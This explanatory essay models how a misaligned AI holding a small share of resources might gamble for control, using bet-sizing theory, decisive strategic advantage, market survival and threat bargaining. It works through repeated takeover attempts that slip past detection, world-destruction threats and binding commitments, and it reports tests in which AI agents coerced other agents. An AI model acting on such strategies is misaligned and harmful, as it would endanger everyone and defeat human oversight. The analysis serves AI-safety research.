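A paperclip maximiser has a reason to avoid ruin, but planning for a billion years does not make it more cautious. The acceptance rule does not depend on how long or valuable the future is, because a future a thousand times larger multiplies both the loss from ruin and the gain from success by a thousand. A patient AI with a 1% share still accepts a risk of ruin of up to 90% for a chance at a 10% share.

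Patience does more to discourage recklessness when the profits come early and the disaster comes late. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that care more about later profits find pacing easier to sustain. An AI that wants quick results might therefore be more dangerous than one with distant goals, but patience gives little protection against a gamble for a permanent share of the future.

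How an AI values additional resources probably matters more. The research organisation Forethought proposes in *Risk-Averse AIs* that companies train AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, whatever their other goals. Such a system is risk-averse, meaning it values a gamble at less than its average payoff. It would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, an AI with 1% would accept up to a 68% risk of losing everything for a chance at 10%, which is still alarming. The limit would be 90% if its satisfaction grew in proportion to its share. An AI that is almost content with 1% would accept very little risk, and people could probably pay it not to gamble at all. The difficulty is that developers would have to instil this attitude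 in a system whose other goals they had got wrong.

An AI can lose its caution if its prospects without the gamble are poor. If it expects its developers to shut it down or replace it, the *a* in the rule is close to zero, and it will accept almost any risk, however long-term its goals are. A human leader who expects prison after losing office may reason similarly.

Shared goals, by contrast, make an AI less willing to gamble. Suppose ten AI systems hold 1% each and all want paperclips, and one of them can gamble to reach 10% at the expense of everyone outside the group. If it cares only about how many paperclips there will be, it should count the shares of all ten. Success raises their total from 10% to 19%, so the largest risk it will accept falls from 90% to 47%.

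## Whether one gamble can end the competition

The gambles described so far could ruin everybody, but an actor can also gamble with only its own holdings. An AI with 1% of all influence might use all of it in an attempt to take control of the other 99%. If the attempt failed, the AI would be finished and its rivals would carry on much as before. It could instead make a long series of small bets to try to build up its share. Which plan is more likely to win it everything depends mostly on the odds and how much time it has.

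### Fair bets

A bet is fair if it leaves the gambler's average holdings unchanged. Suppose the AI starts with a 1% share and makes fair bets until it has either everything or nothing. Its average share at the end is still 1%, so its chance of winning everything is also 1%. By the same reasoning, a gambler that starts with share x wins everything with probability x. That probability is lower if the gambler sometimes stops partway and keeps what it has, so x is the upper limit.

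A gambler who starts with 1% of the resources and makes fair bets has a 1% chance of winning everything, whether through one long shot that multiplies the stake a hundredfold, a run of doublings or thousands of tiny wagers. The rivals still hold 99% on average, although that average includes the one case in a hundred in which they lose everything. Ten gamblers with 1% each have at most a 10% chance between them, because only one can end up with everything. So fair gambling doesn't contradict Christiano's claim, which is about expected shares.

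This limit assumes that the gambler cannot lose more than it owns. If the gambler can borrow and default, the lenders absorb part of any loss, so a bet at fair odds is favourable to the gambler.

### Favourable bets

Suppose instead that the AI has a 60% chance of winning each bet, and that it either gains or loses the amount it stakes. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how to play such games in a 1965 book, and Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their results through two opposite strategies. A timid player always stakes one unit, while a bold player stakes everything it has, or just what it needs to reach the target if that is less.

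Take the timid player first, with one percentage point as the unit. Let r be the chance that a player with a single point eventually loses it, if play could go on forever. The player loses the first bet with probability 0.4. If it wins, it has two points and must lose a net point twice over to be ruined, which has probability r × r. Therefore

r = 0.4 + 0.6r²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 is the correct one when the odds are favourable. The AI therefore escapes ruin about a third of the time, and if it does, it is almost certain to reach 100%. Siegrist's exact formula for a finite target also gives a 33.3% chance of reaching it. Nearly all the danger comes at the start, because a player with ten points would have to lose a net ten points to be ruined, which has a probability of (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%.

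The bold player needs six wins in a row to go from 1% to 64%, and the chance of that is 4.7%. It then stakes the 36 points it still needs. If it loses, it has 28 points left and can try again, so from 64% it succeeds about 76% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 3.6%, roughly a ninth of the timid player's.

*Continuous-Time Red and Black* gives a more general rule for a player who has no deadline and whose position changes continuously. The player should choose the bet with the highest average gain relative to its variance, a measure of how widely the results spread. Doubling a stake doubles the average gain but quadruples the variance, so small stakes have the better ratio when the odds are favourable. When the odds are unfavourable, the average gain is negative, and large stakes are better because they bring the ratio closer to zero.

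### Kelly's stake

One-point bets are needlessly slow for a player that already has 50 points. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) asked what fraction of their money a gambler should stake on each bet to make it grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, that fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 60% − 40% = 20%. With this stake, a typical gambler's holdings grow by about 2% per bet.

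Staking more raises the average but makes the typical result worse. Staking 40% raises average holdings by 8% per bet, while a typical gambler's holdings slowly shrink. Staking 100% raises the average by 20% per bet, so after ten bets it is about six times the starting amount. But by then 99.4% of the gamblers are broke, and the whole average comes from the other 0.6%, who have each multiplied their money by 1,024.

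These are the results for a gambler that starts with 1% and wins 60% of its bets:

| Stake on each bet | Chance of reaching 100% | Number of bets if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 3.6% | Usually 7 |
| One percentage point | 33% | About 475 on average |
| A tenth of a point | 98% | About 4,950 on average |
| A fifth of its holdings | 100%, if it can always make a smaller bet | About 230 on average |

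Kelly accepted that if play stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with being rich. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that his rule does not suit every investor, even in the long run. An AI that wants the highest average share would stake everything if it had only a few bets to make and was still far from 100%. With unlimited time it would prefer small stakes, because the enormous winnings that make constant all-in betting look good on average are impossible when nobody can own more than 100%.

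### When rivals can make the same bets

So far only the AI has had favourable odds, and those odds must have a source. Kelly's gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire before anyone else hears them, though with some errors. When the posted odds are fair, the fastest possible growth of the gambler's money equals the rate at which the wire transmits information. An AI's advantage might similarly come from a discovery that its rivals have missed, and would then shrink as they caught up.

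If everyone can make the favourable bets, the AI's prospects are much worse. Bell and Cover (1988), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, consider investors who choose from the same opportunities, one of whom maximises long-run growth as Kelly recommends. If another investor starts with the same amount, the ratio of its wealth to the growth-maximiser's averages at most 1, whatever strategy it uses. It therefore has at most a 1-in-99 chance of ending up with 99 times the growth-maximiser's wealth. An AI that starts with 1% must outgrow a majority with 99% by that same factor just to draw level, so if the majority bets as Kelly recommends, the AI's chance of doing so is at most about 1%. An AI that made the same bets as the majority would never draw level, because both fortunes would rise and fall in the same proportion.

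The AI's 33% chance therefore depends on the majority leaving favourable bets to others. The majority loses less if it is only moderately cautious. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) models an investor that wants the largest possible share of the wealth it and one rival hold between them. Kelly's stake is the best reply to a rival that also uses it. If the rival is richer and slightly too cautious, the investor should stake slightly more than Kelly's amount, and if the richer rival is slightly too bold, the investor should stake less. So a timid majority gives a small actor some reason to take risks, but these results do not justify staking everything. The model also assumes that no investment can lose its entire value, so the results have little bearing on an all-or-nothing bid for control.

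### When boldness does better

When the odds are unfavourable, bold play gives the AI its best chance of reaching 100%, because each bet loses some of the AI's share on average and bold play finishes in few bets. If the AI starts with 1% and wins only 40% of its even-odds bets, bold play reaches 100% about 0.2% of the time, while one-point bets have practically no chance. Fair bets would have given it a 1% chance. An actor that wanted the highest average share would not play at all at these odds. Bold play makes sense here mainly for an actor that has little use for anything short of complete control, or that expects to lose its share anyway.

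*Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* finds an equilibrium in which the disadvantaged player bets boldly and the favoured player bets timidly. On this reasoning, a majority with better technology than its challenger would prefer a long contest with many small rounds, while the challenger would want to settle everything in a few.

A deadline also makes large stakes more attractive. Suppose the AI wins 60% of its bets but has time for only seven. With one-point stakes, it can reach 8% at best. With bold play, staking as much as possible each time, it has a 2.8% chance of reaching 100%. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves that bold play remains the best strategy at unfavourable odds when time is limited. At favourable odds, the best stake depends on how much time is left, because good odds favour small stakes while a deadline favours large ones.

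A rival can create such a deadline by coming close to a final victory. If the AI expects to lose its 1% next month, it gives up nothing by taking a gamble with a 0.2% chance of success.

Being able to fail and try again has a larger effect than bad odds or a deadline. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar every week on the bet with the highest average return, because a loss this week does not reduce next week's stake. An AI that can keep trying to seize control after failing is in a similar position. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

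That number depends heavily on its assumptions, though. If each failure carries a 10% chance that others catch the AI and shut it down, its overall chance of success falls to about 17%, and if they always shut it down after the first failure, to 2%. The attempts also have to fail for different reasons, because fifty attempts that all depend on the same mistaken idea are hardly better than one.

### Decisive advantage

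The calculations above treat 100% as the end of the game, because a gambler that owns everything has no rivals left. To end the competition for good, a real actor would need something like a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this concept in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to achieve complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the necessary lead depends on the circumstances, since technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, because the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

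The main argument that AI could quickly produce such a lead is that it could speed up research. Suppose one developer builds AI that makes research ten times faster, and its nearest rival does the same six months later. In those six months, the leader makes five years' worth of ordinary progress. On the 18-month schedule that Gan assumed for racing laboratories, a rival six months behind would still have a third of the schedule left when the leader built AI that surpasses human scientists. However, nobody has observed such a transition.

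One reply is that research is only part of what an actor needs to dominate the world. If a new weapon takes two years to build, and AI does not speed up the building, a leader whose knowledge is five years ahead still has its weapons only six months before the rival. The rival may also notice the construction or steal the design. Such delays could make winning a race to advanced AI less valuable than it looks, but they would not help much against a weapon that is mostly software or that a small factory could make in secret.

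A lead does not have to last. O'Keefe's *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* responds to Maxwell Tabarrok, who found the history of war reassuring. Death rates in war show no clear long-run trend, despite centuries of new weapons. Tabarrok suggested that this is partly because every attacker must also defend itself. States struggle to keep new technologies secret, so an attacker has to expect its victims or their neighbours to use the same weapons against it.

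O'Keefe thinks death rates are a poor measure of whether attackers have the advantage, and would look at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States together control about 30% of the world's land, and he is nearly certain that no four political groups controlled even 1% of it 100,000 years ago. More importantly, he argues that the long-run trend is irrelevant, because a society that loses everything during a brief period of offensive advantage gets no benefit if defence recovers later. An advantage that is likely to be brief also gives its holder a reason to attack before it disappears.

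A temporary advantage can lead a patient competitor to take large risks without any change in its values. Suppose an actor controls half of everything and has a 60% chance of winning any even-odds bet. If it expects to keep this advantage, it should make small bets and will almost certainly win in the end. If the advantage will last for only one bet, a small stake would gain it almost nothing, while staking everything it has would give it a 60% chance of controlling everything.

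O'Keefe also doubts that the usual check on attackers, that others copy their weapons, would apply to AI. An AI might keep its weapons secret, design weapons that people cannot operate, or take away people's power before they can copy anything. This shows that a temporary lead could be enough, but not that such a lead is likely. Many societies have conquered others, but none has conquered the whole world. O'Keefe also considers humans facing a misaligned AI, whereas the majority in Christiano's example has its own AI and 99 times the minority's resources.

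If both sides have comparable AI, the majority should usually find a decisive technology first. If the chance of finding it first is proportional to research effort, an AI with 1% of the effort succeeds 1% of the time, the same as its chance of winning through fair bets. To do better, the AI would need to search more efficiently or to search where the majority refuses to look.

### What makes a gamble final

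Even an actor that wins a large gamble may not have ended the competition. Several further conditions have to hold, and some of them have little to do with technology:

- The winner must be able to defeat every rival, including any it does not know about. This depends on technology and on how widely the rivals have spread their people and machines.
- Rivals must be unable to rebuild or copy the winning technology before the winner has secured its position. This is also mostly a fact about technology, though good secrecy can buy time.
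- The winner must be willing to use its lead. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. People still dispute whether it could have, given its small early stockpile. But an actor that refuses to attack its rivals cannot turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by force, however good its weapons are. This is a fact about values.
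- For a loss to be final too, the others must be able to identify a failed gambler and must be willing to stop it from trying again. Identifying it is a technical problem, whereas the willingness depends on their values.

Values also affect whether a majority can copy the gamble. Suppose anyone who commits a 1% share to some project has a 5% chance of gaining control of everything, and otherwise loses its stake. If only the AI tries, it takes over 5% of the time. If all hundred actors are prepared to try, one after another in random order until somebody succeeds, somebody almost certainly will, but the AI will be the winner only about 1% of the time.

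Copying the gamble restores the AI's expected share to 1%, as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts, because each failure harms only the actor that tried. But one human group would then almost certainly take control of the world at the expense of the other 98. People who value a division of power might reasonably prefer to leave the AI its 5% chance. Their values would then give the AI an advantage, even though it risks only its own holdings.

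## Whether patience recovers lost ground

A cautious majority that refuses such gambles might hope to regain its losses slowly, by saving and investing while its bolder rivals ruin themselves. That plan requires patience, which means giving weight to the far future. Caution means avoiding ruin, and a person can have one trait without the other. A couple who insure their house and spend the rest of their income are cautious but impatient, while an investor who stakes the family estate on a forest that takes eighty years to mature is patient but reckless.

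Economists express patience as a discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies next year's satisfaction when comparing it with this year's. With a factor of 0.99, satisfaction a century away counts for about 37% as much as satisfaction today, and with a factor of 0.95 it counts for about 0.6%.

### A loss that happens once

In the last failure on Christiano's list, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9% because people put only a tenth of their resources into long-run influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. He treats people's long-term preferences as if they were a separate investor that starts with 9.9% of all resources and, like the AI, reinvests everything. If both earn 5% a year, each has about 130 times as much after a century, and the AI's share is still about 9%.

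A one-time loss can still be large. The AI would own half of everything invested if people invested only a hundredth of their resources, and 91% if they invested a thousandth.

Christiano suggests that a majority could recover the advantage by taxing savers. Suppose a government takes half of everyone's savings. If people spend the revenue, the tax leaves the AI's share of savings unchanged, because it halves both funds. The government has to invest the money instead. If humans control 99% of this public fund and the AI controls 1%, matching their starting shares, the AI's overall share falls from 9.2% to 5.1%. So the tax works only if people will save collectively what they would not save individually. Many countries already do this on a small scale through compulsory pensions.

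Such a tax could also make the AI more reckless. An AI that expects to reach a 9% share by saving will gamble for 10% only if the chance of ruin is below 10%. An AI that expects taxes to hold it at 1% will take the same gamble if the chance of ruin is anything below 90%.

Wei Dai thought Christiano's treatment of the problem was too glib. People might decide, on reflection, that they should have given the long-term future much more weight. They could then lose much of the potential value of the universe through a single loss of influence, and Dai was not sure that it would happen only once. Christiano replied that he does worry about people failing to understand or care about the long-term future, and especially that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, which is worse than dropping out of the competition.

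Part of the disagreement is about whether impatience is a preference or a mistake. People who spend nine tenths of their resources give up influence in exchange for something they value, unless they would later regret it, in which case they have only lost influence. Intent-aligned AI does not necessarily protect them from that mistake. It may invest their money as skilfully as any rival, but they still decide how much to invest.

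### A gap that keeps widening

Christiano's conclusion depends on people reinvesting everything their fund earns. If they spend part of it, the AI's holdings grow faster than theirs. If people start with 99 times as much as the AI, it catches up in about 460 years if its holdings grow one percentage point a year faster, and in about 46 years if they grow ten points faster.

Suppose the AI reinvests all its returns and people spend half of theirs. When investments return 2% a year, the AI's wealth grows one percentage point faster than people's. At a 20% return, the same habits widen the gap to ten points. If advanced AI makes the economy grow much faster, people who keep spending half their returns could lose their majority of the wealth ten times sooner.

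If a rival's successful gamble cuts the aligned coalition's share from 99% to 50%, and the coalition then grows one percentage point a year faster than the rival, it needs about 460 years to get back to 99%. But the more patient side can save more and grow faster, and that may well be the rival AI. A paperclip maximiser wants nothing for itself until it starts making paperclips, whereas people need food and want leisure. However, an AI that wants quick results, or expects its developers to replace it soon, has little reason to save.

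### Who survives in markets

Economists have studied a similar contest between investors, in which wealth takes the place of influence. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that firms that maximise their returns gain resources, while other firms lose them. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys attempts to state this argument mathematically. It includes a result by Dutta and Radner that a firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends will almost surely fail in finite time, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving. The firms that survive are therefore not always the ones that serve their owners best.

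*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models overconfident "noise traders" who misjudge how much returns vary and so take too much risk. Assuming that these traders do not affect prices, they can earn higher average returns than rational investors who dislike risk about as much. With a probability close to one, they eventually hold a high share of all wealth, even though they consume more.

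Blume and Easley object that if prices do not respond to noise traders, rational traders cannot profit from the noise traders' mistakes. They also reject the idea that noise traders can thrive as a group while most of them do badly. In their counterexample, each trader bets on its own coin. Suppose every coin lands heads 60% of the time and a correct bet doubles the money placed on it. Informed traders put 60% of their money on heads and 40% on tails, while overconfident traders put 90% on heads and 10% on tails. The overconfident traders' average holdings grow by 16% a round, compared with 4% for the informed traders, but a typical overconfident trader loses about a quarter of its money each round.

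Over ten rounds, a million overconfident traders would raise their joint share from 50% to about 75% against a million informed ones. In the long run, however, every overconfident trader falls behind, and the group's share shrinks towards zero. A contest with AI might end before that happens. If developers run many copies of a reckless system, the copies' joint share could grow for some time before their losses reduce it.

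Traders' wealth depends on how much they save as well as how they bet. In earlier work, Blume and Easley assumed that all traders use the same savings rule. Under that assumption, traders who bet as Kelly recommends end up with all the wealth, but if nobody bets that way, the best forecasters do not necessarily come out ahead. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. In that case, the most accurate forecasters prosper most among equally patient traders.

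Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved that discount factors and beliefs alone decide who survives, under fairly strong assumptions:

- Traders live forever.
- Total consumption always stays between a fixed floor and a fixed ceiling.
- Markets are complete, which means that traders can bet on every event that affects them.
- A trader whose consumption approaches zero would give almost anything for a little more.

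Each trader has a survival index, equal to the logarithm of its discount factor minus its belief error, a measure of how wrong its beliefs are. A trader whose index is lower than another trader's eventually consumes almost nothing. For example, a trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has a belief error of about 0.02, which lowers its index about as much as cutting its discount factor by 0.02 would. With a discount factor of 0.99, this trader outlasts a perfectly informed rival with a factor of 0.96, but not one with a factor of 0.98.

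The index does not depend on attitude to risk because of how the traders share consumption. Suppose two traders have the same patience and the same beliefs, but one is more risk-averse. They will trade until the value of an extra unit of consumption to one is a fixed multiple of its value to the other, in every outcome and at every date. If one trader's consumption fell towards zero, an extra unit would become enormously valuable to that trader, and therefore to the other as well. Both would then be consuming almost nothing, which the floor under total consumption rules out, so both survive.

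The same floor also excludes ruin, so the theorem covers only a trader's dislike of swings in its own consumption. It does not show that actors who refuse to gamble with everyone's survival keep their share.

### Where risk attitudes matter after all

If markets are incomplete, an optimist can drive out a better-informed rival. Blume and Easley give an example with two investors who buy the same asset. One correctly expects its money to double each period, and the other wrongly expects its money to triple. The optimist saves more, as a more patient investor would, and the market offers no asset that would let the informed investor bet against the optimist's forecast. If they start with equal wealth, the informed investor has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. Markets are incomplete for the events that matter most in a contest with AI, since nobody could collect on a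 bet that humanity will die out.

*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models two traders who each own half of a stock. The stock pays a single dividend at a distant date, and neither trader consumes anything before then. One of them misjudges how fast the dividend will grow, but both have the same risk aversion. The paper measures risk aversion on a scale where Kelly's gambler scores 1 and more cautious investors score higher. At a score of 1, the mistaken trader never survives. At higher scores, a moderate optimist survives and the rational trader does not, while pessimists and extreme optimists still die out. If both traders score 2 and the dividend has a volatility of 15% a year, a trader who overestimates its annual growth by up to 4.5 percentage points outlasts the rational one.

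The moderate optimist wins because of its effect on prices. It bids up claims that pay out in good times, which makes claims that pay out in bad times cheap. The rational trader buys the cheap claims, and so gives up wealth in many of the most likely outcomes. Buying this protection is reasonable by the rational trader's own values, but it almost certainly ends up with a negligible share of the wealth.

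Growth also matters when traders do consume along the way. According to Blume and Easley, this is mainly because traders want steady consumption over time, not because they dislike risk, though a single number in these models describes both preferences. A trader who expects to be richer later and wants steady consumption will spend more now. When the economy grows by 2% a year, one extra point of risk aversion does as much damage to a trader's survival index as a fall in its discount factor from 0.99 to 0.97. At 20% growth, the equivalent fall is from 0.99 to about 0.825. Fast growth could therefore make a preference for steady consumption a serious competitive disadvantage.

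*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) combines accuracy, patience and risk aversion in a single index for investors who may be wrong about the economy's average growth. If all investors have the same preferences, the mistaken ones cannot survive in the long run, although with realistic numbers they disappear extremely slowly. If preferences differ even slightly, an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate. A contest with AI would probably involve growth, incomplete markets and large differences in preferences, so a cautious majority should not count on the result that mistaken investors disappear.

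### What patience needs

In all these models, investors keep what they save because nobody can steal it. If an actor earns 4% a year on its savings but has a 5% chance each year of losing them all to a thief or a hostile government, its average holdings shrink by about 1.2% a year, so waiting is a losing strategy. Where no one can keep others from using a resource, even a patient actor may have to take its share before others do. While humans control 99% of resources and can act together, they can probably protect their own property and decide how much to protect the AI's. If they let the AI's savings grow until it holds most of the world's wealth, the AI may end up deciding whose property is protected.

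Patience also works slowly. On the 18-month schedule that Gan assumed for racing laboratories, an AI that grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else would raise its share from 1% to only about 1.2%. A single successful gamble could double its share in the same period. A more patient majority likewise could not recover a loss by saving before the race ended. Differences in patience matter much more if the race ends without a winner and both sides keep investing for generations. Human savers die, so they would need heirs or institutions that stick to the plan, while an AI might pursue the same goal throughout.

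Finally, patience works only if nobody else wins for good in the meantime. The market models include no equivalent of a decisive advantage, and a contest that can end suddenly may end before patience recovers the lost ground. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that some reckless actor takes permanent control or destroys everything. The chance that this has not happened is 63% after 46 years but only about 1% after 460 years. The majority would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.01% to have a 95% chance of getting through the 460 years.

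## Threats by those who mind destruction less

Saving and investing don't help a majority that has to answer a threat today. In Christiano's example of value-sensitive bargaining, 99% of agents hold one set of values, X, and the other 1% hold another, Y. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. Below, X and Y also refer to the two groups.

### What each side can demand

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two rational parties would divide something. His rule starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. When both parties value the prize in proportion to its size, each gets its disagreement payoff, and they split whatever is left evenly. If the whole prize is worth 1, and X and Y would get u and v without a deal, X's share is

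x = (1 + u − v)/2

| What happens without a deal | X's payoff without a deal | Y's payoff without a deal | X's share in a deal | Y's share in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep what they have | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Y destroys a tenth of everything | 0.891 | 0.009 | 0.941 | 0.059 |
| Y destroys everything | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y destroys everything, and X counts that as worse than owning nothing | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

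In the last row, X thinks ruin is as bad as owning everything would be good. A deal that leaves X with nothing still improves its position by 1, from −1 to 0, and Y also gains 1, from 0 to 1. Under Nash's rule, this is an even split of the gains.

A threatener, like a gambler, benefits from having little to lose and from not minding ruin, and either is enough by itself. If X and Y each held half of everything and cared only about their shares, a threat of destruction would gain Y nothing. If X also counted ruin as −0.5 rather than 0, the same threat would cut X's share from a half to a quarter.

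In 1953, Nash extended his theory by letting the parties choose the disagreement point. Before bargaining, each side announces what it will do if they fail to agree, and cannot back out. By the formula above, X wants u − v to be as large as possible and Y wants it as small as possible, so a good threat harms the other side more than the side that makes it. If the world were destroyed, Y would lose 0.01 and X would lose 0.99. Destroying the world is therefore a good threat for Y and a bad one for X, even if both have the same weapon.

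One of the 99 groups within X could make the same threat as Y for itself, since it also has only 1% to lose. But nearly everything it gained would come from the 98 other groups, which share its values.

Nobody carries out a threat in Nash's model, because both sides know all the payoffs and foresee the deal. But real threateners and their targets can misjudge each other.

### Making the threat believable

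If X refuses, Y would lose its 1% and gain nothing by destroying the world, so Y would prefer to back down. X can work this out in advance and ignore the threat.

The economist Thomas Schelling described ways around this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One is commitment, which means giving up the ability to back down. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel leaves the other to either swerve or crash. An AI might commit itself by rewriting its own code or by handing a weapon to another program that follows fixed instructions.

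Schelling's other method is a threat that leaves something to chance, often called brinkmanship. Y only has to do something that might get out of hand, such as putting its weapons on a hair trigger during a quarrel. It doesn't have to be willing to destroy the world on purpose. With a 5% risk of destruction, X loses 4.95 percentage points on average and Y loses 0.05, so X would rather give up four points than face the risk. If X counts ruin as −1, it loses 9.95 points on average from the same risk. After 14 such episodes, the world is more likely than not to have ended.

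Y can gain from making such threats even if it expects nearly all of them to fail. Suppose it demands four points and will run the 5% risk if X refuses. Y gets 5% if X gives in and an average of 0.95% if X refuses, so the threat benefits Y on average if X has more than about a 1.2% chance of giving in. If Y instead demands half of everything and would certainly destroy the world on refusal, that chance must be above 2%.

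### When the majority can answer in kind

X cannot usefully threaten to destroy the world, but it can threaten things that Y values. Suppose X commits to taking Y's 1% if Y runs the 5% risk and the world survives. If X refuses Y's demand, Y now ends up with nothing whether or not the world survives. Y therefore gains on average from its threat only if the chance of X giving in is more than 20%, compared with 1.2% without X's commitment.

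This works only if somebody is left to punish Y. Against a threat of certain destruction, X must be able to do something to Y that Y considers worse than ruin, either before the destruction or through a device that survives it. If X values ruin at −1 and can bring Y's payoff down to −1 as well, Nash's rule gives each side half. To get its 99% back, X would have to bring Y's payoff down to −1.98.

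Y may have no such weak point. For a paperclip maximiser, ruin means no more paperclips, and X can hardly threaten anything worse. If Y does care about something else, X may have scruples about attacking it. For example, X would find it hard to threaten creatures whose welfare it also cares about, and Y would doubt the threat. X is even worse off if Y can threaten something that only X needs, such as the ecosystems that keep people alive.

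### A policy of never giving in

If Y were certain that X would refuse, a binding threat would only put Y's own 1% at risk. So X could announce that it never gives in and try to make Y believe it. Human leaders find this difficult because everyone knows they may change their minds when threatened. An AI that acts for X might be more convincing if Y could inspect its code.

Some language models already claim to disregard threats. In the coercion tests in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent pressured another to approve something. The attackers punished the target as a demonstration in 65% of the transcripts and made conditional threats in 54%, though the rate of conditional threats ranged from none to nearly all of an attacker's transcripts, depending on the model. When a target refused after a threat, its messages named the coercion in 80% of cases and stated in 77% that it had no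 bearing on the assessment. In 13% of its refusals, claude-sonnet-4-6 added that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

These percentages cover only refusals, so they don't show how often targets gave in. When targets approved, they never cited the threats as a reason in their messages. Either the threats had no effect on those decisions, or the targets didn't report it. A threatener who reads only what a target writes would have trouble telling which.

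### Paying invites more threats

The usual argument for refusing is that paying once attracts more threats. Suppose X starts with 99% of everything and pays 5% of its current holdings each time, which is what avoiding a 5% risk of ruin is worth to it. After 14 threats, from the same group or from others that have seen the method work, X has 48% left.

Suppose instead that X refuses, and that two refusals convince everyone that it won't pay. X then runs a 9.75% risk of ruin and keeps its 99% if the world survives, for an average of about 89%. Two payments would also leave it with about 89%, so refusing is better if X expects more than two threats.

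This argument is strongest for small, repeated threats, such as a protection racket's threats against a shopkeeper. It is much weaker if Y threatens certain destruction, because nobody would be left to learn from the refusal. It also assumes that later threateners know about X's earlier refusals and expect it to keep refusing. A group with a new weapon might think its threat is different.

### Commitment races

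A policy of never giving in has to be in place before Y commits itself to a threat. If Y has already built a device that will carry out the threat and that nobody can disconnect, a promise to refuse comes too late to prevent the threat, and keeping that promise means ruin.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose purely by expected consequences. Unless they worry about their reputation, such agents give in to credible threats. They also make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate. Each agent therefore benefits from committing before the other does. An agent counts as committing first if the other's commitment didn't influence its own, even if the other's was made earlier.

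This gives each side a reason to commit while it still knows little about its rival. Both may then commit without knowing that the other is doing the same, like two drivers who throw away their steering wheels at the same moment. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying, but define it using different theories of fair bargaining. One counts it as bullying to demand more than Nash's solution would give. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

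These theories can recommend very different splits. In the last row of the table, Nash's solution gives Y everything. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives X a third and Y two thirds, because each side gets two thirds of its greatest possible gain. If Y has committed itself to Nash's split and X to the other, they will destroy the world even though each thinks it asked only for what was fair.

The same thing can happen without any theory of fairness. DiGiovanni (2026) gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If checking the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in 60% before either finds out. Letting each side withdraw its demand if the two clash could prevent this, but the agenda notes that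 an AI known to withdraw invites others to demand more, so it may prefer a commitment that it cannot withdraw.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems might not see the disaster coming, because they would gain by committing before they had thought the matter through, and so may be less wise when they commit than they later become. He also argues that AIs might carry out terrible threats even though people seldom do, because an AI could bind itself more easily than a person can, might be harder to punish, and might care less about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is a big one.

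An April 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that superintelligent AI could resist a rival's influence by not simulating the rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim was that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster, which would be useful but far from an easy solution to the problem.

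So far, intelligence alone doesn't look like a reliable way out of the race. More intelligence helps an agent foresee a clash, but may also help it see that thinking for longer would weaken its position.

### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to try to make the result harmless if Y makes a threat and X refuses. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this approach in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" for it in a 2017 blog post.

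Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) use this case to explain surrogate goals in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob tells the AI agent that makes decisions for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending $100 on the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the new threat, Bob loses nothing.

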